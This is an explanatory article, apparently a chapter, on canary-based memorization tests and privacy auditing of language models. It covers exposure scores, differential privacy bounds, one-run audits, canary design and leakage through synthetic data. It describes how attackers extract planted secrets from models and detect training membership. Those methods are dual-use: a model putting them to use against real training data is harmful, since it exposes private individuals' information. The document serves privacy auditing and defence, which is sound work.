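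The same thing happened with the nine-digit canary. The most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, but the planted number began with 2. The planted sentence had a probability of about 1 in 25,000, or 14.63 bits.

An attacker who can see token probabilities can search for a canary instead of relying on greedy decoding. Carlini and colleagues wrote a search algorithm that always extends the most probable partial code next, which lets it skip most of the possibilities. It found a nine-digit canary in about 100,000 queries, instead of the billion needed to try every code. They then tested it on many models that had memorized a canary to different degrees. The search always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31.

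A high exposure score predicts extraction well for an attacker who has access to the model's token probabilities and knows the canary's format, but the researchers acknowledge that real attackers may have neither.

### What the first experiments found

The models in *The Secret Sharer* are small and old, and most are recurrent networks, an earlier design than today's transformers. Carlini and colleagues planted canaries in several kinds:

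| Model | Canary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Character model, 5 megabytes of financial news | Nine random digits, one copy | Ranked first among a billion |
| English–Vietnamese translator, 100,000 sentence pairs | A social security number in both languages | About 1,000 times as likely as chance after one copy, fully memorized after four |
| Word model, 500 megabytes of Wikipedia | Eight random words, five copies | Extractable from the most accurate version, much less exposed in some others of similar accuracy |
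| Smart Compose, billions of word sequences from emails | One or three random words in a fixed phrase, 1 to 10,000 copies | No sign of memorization when very rare, exposure of about 10 at 10,000 copies |

Smart Compose is a Google feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. Google trained it on the messages of millions of users, so a leak could have revealed one user's private words to another. An exposure of 10 puts a canary in roughly the top thousandth of candidates, which is still too low for the search algorithm to find it. Canaries made up a far larger share of the small models' training data, which helps explain why those models memorized so much more from so few copies.

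Memorization began early in training. A nine-digit canary in a small sample of the financial news had an exposure of 3 after one pass over the data and 8 after three. In a similar experiment, exposure peaked at the tenth pass, when the model also performed best on unseen text, and did not rise further as the model began to overfit. Stopping training before the model overfit would therefore not have prevented memorization. Weight decay and dropout, two standard remedies for overfitting, did not prevent it either.

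Other training choices had a large effect on exposure. For one size of network, average exposure was 9.0 when each update used 16 examples and 32.5 when it used 128, although both versions ended with almost the same loss. Training with differential privacy cut exposure from 31 to between 1.1 and 3.2, even at settings too weak to give a meaningful mathematical guarantee. The test is mainly meant for comparisons like these, which let a developer choose the training method that leaks least.

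Carlini and colleagues also tested whether models memorize real secrets as they do planted ones. They took senders from the Enron email collection who had written out at least one credit card or social security number, and trained a separate model on each sender's emails. The ten secrets had exposures between 10 and 52, far above chance, and the search algorithm extracted three of them. This is direct evidence that models can memorize secrets nobody planted. However, each model trained repeatedly on a few megabytes from one person, which is much more like a small fine-tuning job than pretraining.

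### Random draws and proof of training

The chances in the rank table hold for any model because they come from the tester's random draw. They would not hold if the tester picked 1234, since a model may favor 1234 without having trained on the canary. The tester also knows which codes were in the training data, whereas WikiMIA's membership labels are guesses. A leaked canary also exposes no real patient's details.

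A known chance baseline is also useful in court. Suppose a publisher sues a developer and offers a membership inference attack as evidence that the developer trained on its articles. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that this evidence is unsound because the publisher can't show that the attack has a low false-positive rate. Measuring this rate for one article would require training many versions of the model without the article and counting how often the attack flagged it. An outsider doesn't know the rest of the training data and couldn't afford the training runs.

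Testing the attack on other articles doesn't reliably show how often it wrongly flags a particular text. In one of the paper's examples, half of all models trained without a certain text happen to predict it well, while every other unseen text is hard to predict. The attack wrongly flags that text as training data for half of those models, but testing it on the others produces no false positives.

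Suitable comparison articles are also hard to find. Articles published after the training cutoff have the same date problem as WikiMIA. Articles published just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but the developer may have last visited the publisher's site a year earlier, in which case the articles from just before the cutoff were never in the training data.

A publisher could instead compare each article with its own unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that a finished article differs from a draft, and that publishing a text changes what other people write. They imagine that J. K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random and could equally have drawn "Leo Osborne". A model that never trained on her books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles repeat the name.

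A random canary escapes these objections. Suppose the publisher hides a random nine-digit number in the code of a web page before the developer collects it, and later ranks that number against all the others. If the number had no influence on the training data, the finished model is independent of the draw. At most $k$ of the $N$ candidates can rank in the top $k$ for any given model, so the chance that the publisher happened to draw one of them is

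$$\Pr(\text{rank} \le k \mid \text{not trained on the number}) \le \frac{k}{N}$$

For a false-positive rate of 1%, the number must rank in the top 1% of candidates, which means an exposure of at least 6.64, however many digits it has. The publisher needs no extra models and no information about the rest of the training data.

The argument requires that the publisher draw the number uniformly at random and that the number not affect anything else the developer collects. A string that only web crawlers read probably meets the second condition, unlike the name of a famous character.

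Even then, a high rank shows only that the string reached the training data, possibly through another site's copy of the page. A low rank is only weak evidence that the developer didn't collect the page, because the rarest Smart Compose canaries left no measurable trace even though they were in the training data, and a developer's cleaning software might delete hidden text before training.

Dana could try a similar test with the last four digits of her phone number, which are nearly random. But her number may also appear in other letters, so a high rank would suggest that the clinic had trained on something containing it, not necessarily her referral letter.

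Zhang and colleagues accept membership inference in a privacy audit, where the auditor controls the training data and can leave out randomly chosen records to measure false positives. They also accept long word-for-word extraction as proof that a model was trained on the text, since a model is very unlikely to produce a long, unusual passage by chance.

### Exposure, exact recovery and membership

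When a developer reports that a model "memorized" its canaries, the claim can rest on any of three tests. For four-digit codes, they compare as follows:

| Test | What the tester checks | Result expected by chance | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | How high the true code ranks among the candidates | Median of about 1 | Token probabilities |
| Exact recovery | Whether the model outputs the true code | At most 1 success in 10,000 single attempts | Text replies |
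| Membership | Whether planted canaries score higher than control canaries | AUC of 0.5 | Usually token probabilities |

The membership test needs only comparable records that the tester left out of training, not a secret with a list of alternatives. *Hubble* (2025), which describes a set of models built for memorization research, includes a simple version. The researchers took pairs of paraphrases, planted one sentence from each pair in the training data, and checked whether the model gave the planted sentence a higher probability. A model that had memorized nothing would do so about half the time.

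The three tests can give very different impressions of the same model. If every planted four-digit code had an exposure of 4, a membership test on a few dozen canaries would easily detect that the model had trained on them. An attacker would still need about 600 guesses to find a given code, and a test for exact recovery would probably recover none. A developer could accurately report either that the canaries were easily detected or that none were recovered.

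Likelihood scores can also mislead if they cover the wrong tokens. In *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026) trained a model until it reproduced 20 text canaries perfectly, each containing a code, then fine-tuned it on other data to see how well it retained them. Three runs per dataset gave 60 results for each. With one dataset, greedy decoding recovered the full code in 53 of 60 cases, but the average loss on the first 20 tokens barely changed because the damage was in the last token of the code, just outside those 20. With another dataset, the 20-token average got worse, but about 99% of the change came from the wording before the code, and the model still reproduced every code.

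Fan and colleagues recommend scoring the whole secret separately from the surrounding text and reporting exact recovery over at least four attempts. They selected their cases after seeing the results, so their results can't be used to estimate how often the measures disagree.

### Memorization tests in developers' reports

According to *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Google reported testing whether planted canaries could be recovered from PaLM 2, while for Gemini 1.5 and Gemma 2 it reported how often the models reproduced passages sampled from their training data. The second method uses the 50-token test. It covers real training text, but the tester doesn't control how often each passage appeared or how predictable it was.

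*Gemma* (2024) reports that the first version of Google's open-weight Gemma model had memorized some potentially personal data. It also reports that counting approximate matches, which differ from the original by up to 10%, raised the amount of memorized text by roughly half. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports a memorization rate below 0.1% and no highly sensitive personal data in the output.

*Gemma 2* also states that 0.00026% of the memorized data contained personal information of a less sensitive kind. This figure is hard to interpret. If it is a share of the memorized passages, there must have been at least 385,000 of them, and with a memorization rate below 0.1%, that would require a sample of more than 385 million passages. The figure may instead be a share of everything tested.

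The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found even lower memorization rates. Approximate matches were roughly 24 times as common as exact ones, so an exact-match test would have missed most of the memorized text. An automated scan found no personal information in the memorized outputs. The report cites similar audits in the PaLM, Gemini and Llama 3 reports.

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, applied the same test to the model that Google pretrained with differential privacy. They sampled about a million passages and detected no memorization, exact or approximate. VaultGemma trained on the same data as Gemma 2, and it produced no matches even on text that is generally predictable, so the result is a control for the other Gemma models. It is only a rough one because VaultGemma is much weaker, about as capable as GPT-2.

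A sample of a million can miss rare leaks. If it contains no matches, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in a million, at the 95% confidence level. VaultGemma's training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or 130 billion passages of 100 tokens. If the sample represented them evenly, the test alone could not rule out about 390,000 memorized passages. VaultGemma also has a mathematical privacy guarantee, which most models lack.

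Developers can test rare or repeated records directly by planting text. *Apertus* (2025) describes open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters whose developers planted passages from Project Gutenberg books during pretraining, each appearing between 1 and 128 times. The developers compare these passages to canaries, but chose them to resemble copyrighted books. The passages contain no random secret, so a tester can't compute an exposure score for them and needs similar unplanted passages as a baseline. They represent a novel better than they represent the phone number in Dana's letter.

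## Canaries designed to leak, and the lower bounds they give

The Apertus developers planted passages that resemble real books. Other testers make their canaries as easy to memorize as they can, to find out how badly training can leak in the worst case. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* that developers need such canaries. Researchers who extract training data look for whatever text comes out most easily, and they find plenty. Developers have reported little memorization, but they have mostly planted random strings, which may not be what their models memorize best.

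Attacks alone can't establish the worst case, since someone may always invent a stronger attack. Differential privacy instead limits what any attack could achieve. Testers now express many canary results in terms of its privacy parameter, epsilon.

### The limit that differential privacy sets

Training involves chance, for example in the order of the data, so one dataset can produce many slightly different models. Let $M(D)$ be the model that results from training on dataset $D$, and let $D'$ be the same dataset with one record added or removed. Training is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible models,

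$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome, and $\delta$ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases where that limit fails.

Now suppose $D$ contains Dana's letter and $D'$ doesn't, and let $S$ be all the models for which some attack would flag the letter. The probability on the left is then the attack's true-positive rate (TPR), and the one on the right is its false-positive rate (FPR):

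$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \text{FPR} + \delta$$

Because the definition covers every set $S$, this holds for every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. At a false-positive rate of 1%, no attack can identify more than 2.7% of members if $\varepsilon$ is 1, 7.4% if it is 2, or 55% if it is 4. When $\varepsilon$ is 8, the limit is practically 100%.

The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ also limits what Dana's employer can learn. In the earlier example, a flag was 20 times as likely for a member as for a non-member, so it raised the employer's suspicion from 20% to 83%. If the clinic had trained with an $\varepsilon$ of 2, a flag could be at most 7.4 times as likely for a member (ignoring $\delta$), and it could raise the suspicion to 65% at most.

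The usual way to achieve this is a training method called DP-SGD. An ordinary update adds up the gradients of a batch of examples, where each gradient is the change one example would make to the weights. DP-SGD first shrinks any gradient that exceeds a set length, so that no example can move the weights far. It then adds random noise to the sum to hide the small effect each example still has. Adding up the possible leakage over all updates gives a proven upper limit on $\varepsilon$. The noise also makes the model less capable.

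### From an attack to a lower bound

The same inequality can be turned around. An attack with known error rates shows that $\varepsilon$ is at least

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln \frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

Panda and colleagues fine-tuned language models on PersonaChat, a set of conversations in which people describe themselves. Each of their canaries was an ordinary piece of text followed by a secret one token long. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open-weight model, a simple attack based on the loss caught 49.6% of their specially designed canaries at a false-positive rate of 1%. With random tokens as the secrets, it caught 4.2%. Since $\delta$ is negligible here, the designed canaries give

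$$\varepsilon \ge \ln \frac{0.496}{0.01} \approx 3.9$$

and the random ones give only 1.4. This model had no differential privacy, so there was no promised $\varepsilon$ to check. The figure of 3.9 simply describes how strongly the canaries leaked.

It does not account for sampling error, which matters a lot at low false-positive rates. With 500 planted canaries and 500 controls, for example, a false-positive rate of 1% rests on just five controls, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.3%. Accounting for this and for the smaller uncertainty in the true-positive rate reduces the lower bound at 95% confidence to about 3.0.

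### The Gaussian version

A lower bound on $\varepsilon$ also depends on where the tester sets the threshold, even when the leak is the same. Suppose the scores of planted and control canaries follow two bell curves of equal width, and the attack catches 49.6% of planted canaries at 1% false positives. A stricter threshold, with 0.1% false positives, would catch about 22% and give a bound of 5.4. A looser one, with 10% false positives, would catch 85% and give a bound of only 2.1.

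Gaussian differential privacy avoids this by measuring the distance between the two curves. Training satisfies it with parameter $\mu$ (mu) if telling $D$ from $D'$ by looking at the model is at least as hard as telling a random draw from a standard bell curve from a draw from the same curve shifted by $\mu$. An attack's error rates give the estimate

$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(\text{TPR}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR})$$

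where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For the designed canaries, this is $-0.01 - (-2.33)$, or about 2.3. For the random ones it is 0.6. Real scores need not follow bell curves exactly, and estimates from the far tails, where there are few canaries, are unreliable.

### Auditing with one training run

The definition of differential privacy compares training with and without one record. Auditors originally tested this by training hundreds or thousands of models, half of them with the canary. Training that many large language models is too expensive. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) showed how to get a valid bound from a single run with many canaries.

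The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to plant it, trains the model once and scores all the canaries. The auditor then guesses that the highest-scoring ones were planted and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and can decline to guess about those in between. If training has an $\varepsilon$ guarantee (and $\delta$ is zero), each guess is right with a probability of at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

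whatever the outcomes of the other coin flips. The number of correct guesses can therefore be no higher, statistically, than the number of heads from a coin with this bias. The auditor finds the largest $\varepsilon$ that is too small to explain the actual count.

If 90 of 100 guesses are correct, the lower bound on $\varepsilon$ at 95% confidence is about 1.6. An $\varepsilon$ of 2.2 would make 90 the expected number, but the bound is lower because some of the correct guesses could be luck. The number of guesses also limits how high the bound can be. Panda and colleagues made 100 guesses in each audit, so they could not have shown an $\varepsilon$ above 2.99 at 99% confidence even if every guess had been right.

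Steinke and colleagues tried the method on an image classifier trained with DP-SGD. They gave the auditor unusual power, including access to the model after every update and the ability to insert arbitrary gradients. With 5,000 canaries, they obtained lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 for models proven to have an $\varepsilon$ of at most 1, 2, 4 and 8. They tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result, which they acknowledge makes the true confidence lower than the stated 95%.

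### Why more canaries can weaken the bound

More canaries allow more guesses, which reduces sampling error. But when Steinke and colleagues limited the auditor to planting ordinary images and examining the finished model, the lower bound first rose with the number of canaries and then fell. They suggest that the model lacked the capacity to memorize so many.

Canaries can also interfere with one another. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) illustrates this with an algorithm that takes a list of ones and zeros and publishes only whether the number of ones is odd or even. Someone who knows every entry but one can work out the last with certainty, so the algorithm provides no differential privacy. But if every entry is set by a coin flip and the auditor knows none of the results, the auditor learns nothing about any individual entry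 from the output.

Language models mix the effects of their training texts less extremely. Training on one canary also improves the model's predictions of similar canaries. A control canary may then score high because a similar one was planted, leading the auditor to guess wrongly that the control was planted too.

Keinan and colleagues measured the trade-off in a simplified version of DP-SGD with a guaranteed $\varepsilon$ of 2. The lower bound on $\varepsilon$ averaged 0.49 with 1,000 canaries and 0.62 with 8,000. Beyond a certain number, interference between canaries outweighed the benefit of adding more. The researchers propose telling the auditor the right answer after each guess, so that the auditor can account for the effects of known canaries when guessing about the rest.

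A single run can miss leakage for two other reasons. An algorithm might expose one randomly chosen record completely and protect all the others, so most of the auditor's guesses would be no better than chance. Or it might publish the whole dataset, but only once in a thousand runs, so an audit of one run would probably miss it.

In *Detectability without Interference*, Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) look for canaries whose scores change a lot when they are planted but barely change when other canaries are planted. Their method improved detection and took as little as a hundredth of the computing time of earlier methods for optimizing canaries, but they tested it only on image classifiers.

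All of these methods require the auditor to decide what goes into training. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) compares this to a randomized controlled trial, and an audit of an already released model to an observational study. An auditor of a released model has to correct for other differences between members and non-members, like those that undermined WikiMIA.

### Families of canary

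Testers disagree about what makes a canary easy to memorize. The table describes the main types of canary used in one recent comparison, where every canary was 60 tokens long and the training data was real company emails.

| Canary | How the tester makes it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | Draws each token at random from the whole vocabulary | A small LoRA adapter may be unable to learn it |
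| Filled-in template | Puts a random name, age, address, job and phone number into a fixed self-description | All the canaries share most of their wording |
| Held-out real email | Sets aside emails that differ clearly from all the others | Planting extra copies puts a real person's text at greater risk |
| Rare bigram | Takes two tokens that each occur once in the data but never together, and repeats the pair 30 times | Nobody would write such a text |
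| High-perplexity ending | Keeps the first 30 tokens of a real email and has a model add 30 unlikely ones | Requires access to the private data |
| High-temperature model text | Has a model write an imitation email, with extra randomness | The tester must write a suitable prompt for each dataset |

Temperature controls how often sampling picks unlikely tokens. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged, while a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.75 and 0.25.

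Panda and colleagues went further and added tokens to the vocabulary that occur only in the canaries. Each token has its own row of numbers in the model, and ordinary training on text without that token changes the row very little. A model trained on the canary therefore responds to its special token very differently from one that wasn't. The audit is valid even though no real record contains such a token, because differential privacy's guarantee is supposed to hold for every possible record.

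One study compared several canary designs on GPT-2 models fine-tuned using DP-SGD with a guaranteed $\varepsilon$ of 4. Averaged over four set-ups, the lower bound on $\varepsilon$ at 95% confidence was 0.97 for new tokens, 0.54 for rare bigrams and 0.09 for random tokens. At 99% confidence, random tokens gave a lower bound of zero in every set-up, so an auditor who relied on them would have found no leakage.

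Even these results depended on favorable conditions. The model trained on each canary about 100 times, and when Panda and colleagues cut this to about once, the bound from the new tokens also dropped to zero. They also had to start each canary with random tokens. When they used ordinary text instead, the bound in one set-up fell from 0.84 to 0.63, probably because the model also had to learn how that text would normally continue.

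### High-temperature canaries in Enron emails

The table's comparison comes from a Google paper, *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on about 466,000 messages from the Enron collection, in one pass, using a LoRA adapter of rank 64. For each family, they made 6,000 canaries, planted a random 3,000 and kept the rest as controls. The planted canaries appeared 1, 3, 10 or 30 times each. At ten copies each, they replaced 6.4% of the training data, far more than a developer would want in a real product.

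Mitchell and colleagues made the high-temperature canaries by asking Gemma to write a realistic internal email from a large American energy company around the year 2000. At a temperature of 0.8, Gemma produces a believable message about a delayed propane delivery. At 2, the email starts normally but breaks down into unrelated words, and at 3 it is mostly a jumble of scripts and languages. The prompt uses only general knowledge about the dataset, so the tester can read and repeat the canaries without endangering anyone's privacy.

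The membership attack uses the reference ratio without the averaging, with the original Gemma as the reference model. Mitchell and colleagues then calculate $\mu$ at many thresholds and report the largest value, ignoring sign, so the reported $\mu$ will be somewhat above zero even if the model has memorized nothing. With 3,000 canaries in each group and a small correction that keeps the result finite, perfect separation gives a $\mu$ of 7.17.

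High-temperature canaries were the easiest to identify at every number of copies. Canaries generated by the smaller Gemma 3 1B at a temperature of 2 reached the ceiling of 7.17 when planted ten times each in the 12-billion-parameter model, where the attack could separate all the planted canaries from all the controls.

But more randomness didn't always help. Fully random tokens did worse than high-temperature text with fewer than 30 copies, although the two can look similar. In high-temperature text, each token still depends a little on the ones before it, which seems to help the model memorize the text.

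The best temperature also rose with the adapter's capacity. On the 1-billion-parameter Gemma with ten copies, temperatures of 0.8 to 1 worked best at rank 4, 1.5 at rank 16 and 2 at rank 64. With full fine-tuning, even random tokens reached the ceiling. A canary that exposes the most leakage in one set-up can therefore miss much of it in another.

### Why membership and reconstruction favor different canaries

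Mitchell and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the canaries by giving the model the first 50 tokens and using greedy decoding to produce the next 10. They counted how many endings came within zero to five token edits of the original, then subtracted the number of control canaries that passed the same test. Canaries generated at temperatures between 0.8 and 1.5 gave the best results. Stranger canaries did worse, although they had been easy to identify.

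A canary can be easy to identify as training data even when greedy decoding is very unlikely to reproduce it. Take a hypothetical canary of ten random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary of about 260,000. Each token starts with a probability of around 1 in 260,000. If training makes each one 1,000 times as likely, the canary's log-probability rises by about 100 bits. No control canary would match that, so membership is obvious. But each token still has a probability of only 0.4%, so greedy decoding will almost certainly choose something else.

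The probability of a token in a believable email might rise from 0.3 to 0.6. Ten such tokens add only 10 bits, a much weaker sign of membership. But each token is now the most likely choice at its step, so greedy decoding reproduces all ten.

A membership attack measures how much training changed the probability of a text, while reconstruction depends on how probable the text is after training. A tester who wants to detect as much influence as possible should therefore plant strange text. To test whether a stranger could extract a patient's diagnosis from the model, the planted text should be something the model could plausibly write.

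### Leaks through synthetic data

In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) asked how much a buyer of synthetic records could learn without access to the model that generated them. They fine-tuned the open-weight model Mistral-7B with LoRA on 43,000 movie review excerpts or 120,000 news articles, and had it generate a synthetic dataset of the same size. For each model, they made 1,000 canaries and planted about half of them in the training data.

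The best attack estimates how probable the canary is by counting pairs of neighboring words in the synthetic text. It then compares that estimate with estimates from the synthetic text of four reference models. With ordinary canaries planted 12 times each, the attack had an AUC of 0.74 for reviews and 0.68 for news articles. An attacker who could query the models directly reached 0.91 for reviews and 0.99 for news articles. A canary needed 8 to 16 times as many copies to be as exposed through the synthetic data as through the model.

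A search for copied passages would have found almost nothing. In one test with 50-word canaries planted 16 times each, the synthetic reviews contained hardly any eight-word sequences from a canary, whether or not it was in the training data. On average, 29.6 of a canary's word pairs appeared in the synthetic text if the canary had been planted, and 28.0 if it hadn't. The attack works by detecting many small differences like this.

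Canary design again made a large difference, but in the opposite direction. As the canaries became stranger, detection improved steadily in attacks on the model, but in attacks on the synthetic data it improved a little and then fell to the level of guessing. The model had memorized the strange canaries, but a prompt for a movie review seldom makes it generate text like them.

Meeus and colleagues therefore combined an ordinary beginning, which the model might generate anyway, with a high-perplexity ending that gives it something specific to memorize. For 50-word canaries from movie reviews, an ordinary beginning of 30 words raised the AUC to 0.76, compared with 0.67 for canaries that were unusual throughout. At a 1% false-positive rate, however, the mixed canaries were not the easiest to detect on either dataset, though with about 500 controls those figures depend on only five false positives.

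Mitchell and colleagues built a much stronger attack. They had their fine-tuned Gemma generate 100,000 synthetic emails, then trained a fresh copy of the original Gemma on these emails alone. This auxiliary model absorbs the same faint shifts in wording that the word-pair counts pick up, along with many that they miss. The attacker then runs the ordinary membership attack on the auxiliary model. Training it took about four hours on 32 of Google's chips. The results for canaries planted ten times each were:

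| Canary | μ | Planted canaries caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| High-temperature text, 2.0 | 2.50 | 32.7% |
| High-temperature text, 3.0 | 2.52 | 24.3% |
| High-temperature text, 1.0 | 2.23 | 18.0% |
| High-temperature text, 0.8 | 1.87 | 17.2% |
| High-perplexity ending | 2.04 | 17.2% |
| Held-out real emails | 1.45 | 12.3% |
| Random tokens | 0.61 | 2.4% |

The word-pair attack identified between 1.2% and 1.8% of the same canaries, barely more than chance. Mitchell and colleagues ran it without reference models, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to it, although they ran their own attack without them too.

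The real emails leaked less than most of the designed canaries, at 12.3% compared with up to 32.7%. Still, 12.3% at 1% false positives corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 2.5 before sampling error, even though the dataset was synthetic. Random tokens leaked much less than the real emails, so a tester who planted only random tokens would have concluded that the synthetic data revealed almost nothing and missed the substantial leakage from ordinary messages that appeared ten times.

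Withholding the model did give considerable protection. An attacker with the model could identify the highest-temperature canaries perfectly, but with only the synthetic data, $\mu$ for those canaries fell to about 2.5. Using fewer copies also helped. At three copies, the attack on the synthetic data caught no more than 2.8% of any family tested, though Mitchell and colleagues didn't test real emails with so few copies.

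### What a failed attack leaves open

If an attack flags far more planted canaries than controls, the gap gives a lower bound on how much the training leaked. Only chance can make this bound too high, and at a 95% confidence level that happens at most 5% of the time. If the attack fails, the leak may be small, or the canaries or the attack may be too weak to reveal it.

Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter Gemma using DP-SGD with very little noise, and planted each canary once. The proof for this set-up gives a $\mu$ of about 13,000, or roughly 570 under more realistic assumptions. A $\mu$ of 7 already allows nearly perfect identification, so this guarantee is worthless. Yet every older type of canary gave a $\mu$ below 1.35, the level at which an attack catches 75% of members with a 25% false-positive rate. Only high-temperature canaries exceeded it. An auditor using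 only the older types could easily have approved the noise level as safe.

A proof of differential privacy gives an upper limit on privacy loss, which an audit can't do. The limit holds for all attacks and all records, including the worst possible canary. But this assumes that the software does what the proof describes, and mistakes in software are common enough that auditors look for them. If an audit finds a lower bound above the proven limit, the cause is usually an error in the proof or the code.

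The upper and lower limits can also be far apart when both are correct. Steinke and colleagues studied an idealized case in which noise hides each record separately, so canaries can't interfere with one another. The proven upper limit on $\varepsilon$ was 4.38, but the best lower bound from 100,000 canaries was 2.68. Panda and colleagues' lower bound of about 1, for models with a guaranteed upper limit of 4, could therefore mean that the models leaked much less than the guarantee allows, or that the audit missed most of the leakage.

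### What VaultGemma's guarantee covers

Google pretrained its VaultGemma model with such a guarantee. *VaultGemma* reports an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2.0 and a $\delta$ of at most $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. These bounds mean that, at a false-positive rate of 1%, no attack on the model can correctly identify more than 7.4% of members, whatever the attacker knows about the rest of the data.

A "member" here is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or around 750 words. Before training, Google's software packed the documents into sequences of this length. Several short documents could share one sequence, in which case the guarantee covers them together. A long document could be split across several sequences, each of which counts as a separate record.

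The guarantee also applies to each copy of a text separately. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, though for most sources it was fewer than three, and websites often repeat each other's text. Under the standard rule for groups of records, $k$ sequences that contain the same information have a combined $\varepsilon$ of up to $2k$. With two copies, the limit on an attack's true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate rises from 7.4% to 55%. With four, there is practically no limit. The true leakage may be far smaller than these limits allow.

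The guarantee also covers only pretraining. If Dana's clinic fine-tuned VaultGemma on its letters without differential privacy, the guarantee would not protect them. If a company instead uses differential privacy only for fine-tuning, the model keeps everything it memorized in pretraining.

Google's memorization test of VaultGemma, which found no matches in about a million passages, adds little to the model's differential privacy guarantee. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, object that the test probably missed the sequences the model was most likely to memorize. Text that appears many times in the training data is an obvious place to look, because it is the easiest to memorize and the least protected by a guarantee for single sequences. A mobile number in the signature of hundreds of email threads would have essentially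 no guaranteed protection, even in a model trained with differential privacy from the start.

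## How the design of a canary test changes its result

The wording of a canary is one of several choices that affect how much a model appears to leak. In *Unmasking the Secret Code* (October 2026), Avi Schwarzschild, Om Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI varied four other choices: what information the model had while it learned the secret, how often each canary appeared, when it appeared, and which other canaries were in the data. All four had large effects on exposure.

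### The tasks and the three kinds of input

The experiments use supervised fine-tuning, in which each example has an input (a user's request) and a target (the reply the model should learn to give). The model reads the input, but the training loss is computed only on the target.

Every canary has a random code in its target. In one example, the input is a rough draft of an email from a fictional person, Noel Adler, and the target is a polished version with the code 2893 in the signature. The input can contain the code itself (visible), "[redacted]" in its place (redacted), or a transformed version of it, such as 2893 in binary (encoded).

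| Task | Models | Secret | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting emails | Four Qwen3 models, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | Four-digit code in the signature | 66,176 |
| Banking77: sorting bank customers' questions by topic | GPT-OSS-20B | Four-digit request reference | 10,003 |
| TAT-QA: answering questions about financial reports | The same Qwen3 models | Four-digit request reference | 26,418 |
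| Screen reading: finding buttons and fields in screenshots | Four vision-language models, 4 to 32 billion parameters | Code such as PRJ-TQW7-2KMP | 10,000 |

Canaries replaced ordinary examples, so every run on a task had the same length. The models still learned their tasks. On Banking77, fine-tuning without canaries raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 56.1% to 93.1%, and the runs with canaries also ended well above 56.1%.

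To measure memorization, the researchers hid the code in the input and calculated exposure. The maximum exposure is 13.29 for the four-digit codes and 14.29 for the screen codes, and chance alone would give a median of about 1.

### Why a visible code leaves little trace

Median exposure was much lower when the input showed the canary's code than when the code was hidden. For GPT-OSS-20B, the median was 1.18 after 64 appearances of each canary with the code visible, but it reached the ceiling of 13.29 by 16 appearances with the code hidden. For Qwen3-14B on TAT-QA, the median was 0.87 after 512 appearances of each visible code. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the screen task, it was 1.39 after 128 appearances of visible codes, but it hit the ceiling after four appearances of redacted ones.

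This is probably because training does little to make a model store an answer it can copy. With the standard training loss, the push toward the correct token is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If the model copies a visible digit with a probability of 0.99, the push is 0.01. If the digit is hidden and the model gives all ten digits equal probability, the push is 0.9, or 90 times as strong. The model can then reduce its loss only by linking the code to something else in the example, such as Noel Adler's name.

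This explanation requires that the model can copy before fine-tuning begins. At that stage, two of the Qwen3 models reproduced all 256 codes they were given in plain digits. The researchers suggest that a model that hadn't yet learned to copy might memorize even visible codes.

Other experiments gave similar results. *Contrast Matters* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned with contexts similar to the target learned the least in their weights and were more likely to copy. In *TRAP* (2026), Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues trained small Pythia models on invented job applicants' files. The models had to output a portal number that could be derived from details in the file, using a rule the file didn't state. When the rule was a simple lookup table, the models learned it and stored almost none of the numbers. When the rule was too hard to learn, they linked numbers to applicants instead. After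 long training on one of the hard rules, two of the models reproduced 15% to 20% of the training applicants' numbers from the name and application ID alone.

Visible data can still leak. In the same study, contact details that the model only had to copy from the file left stronger traces at higher learning rates. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on hospital discharge summaries in which people's names appeared only in the inputs. They then prompted each model with the text before a name and the name's first letter. Llama 3.2 1B completed the name correctly 91 times, up from 25 before fine-tuning. But both totals covered just 15 distinct names, and for an 8-billion-parameter Llama the count fell from 83 to 48, so it's unclear how much fine-tuning added to the leakage.

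The OpenAI team also tested inputs that contained all the information in the code but made the model work for it. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B after four appearances per canary:

| What the training screenshot showed | Median exposure with the code hidden |
|---|---|
| The code itself | 1.23 |
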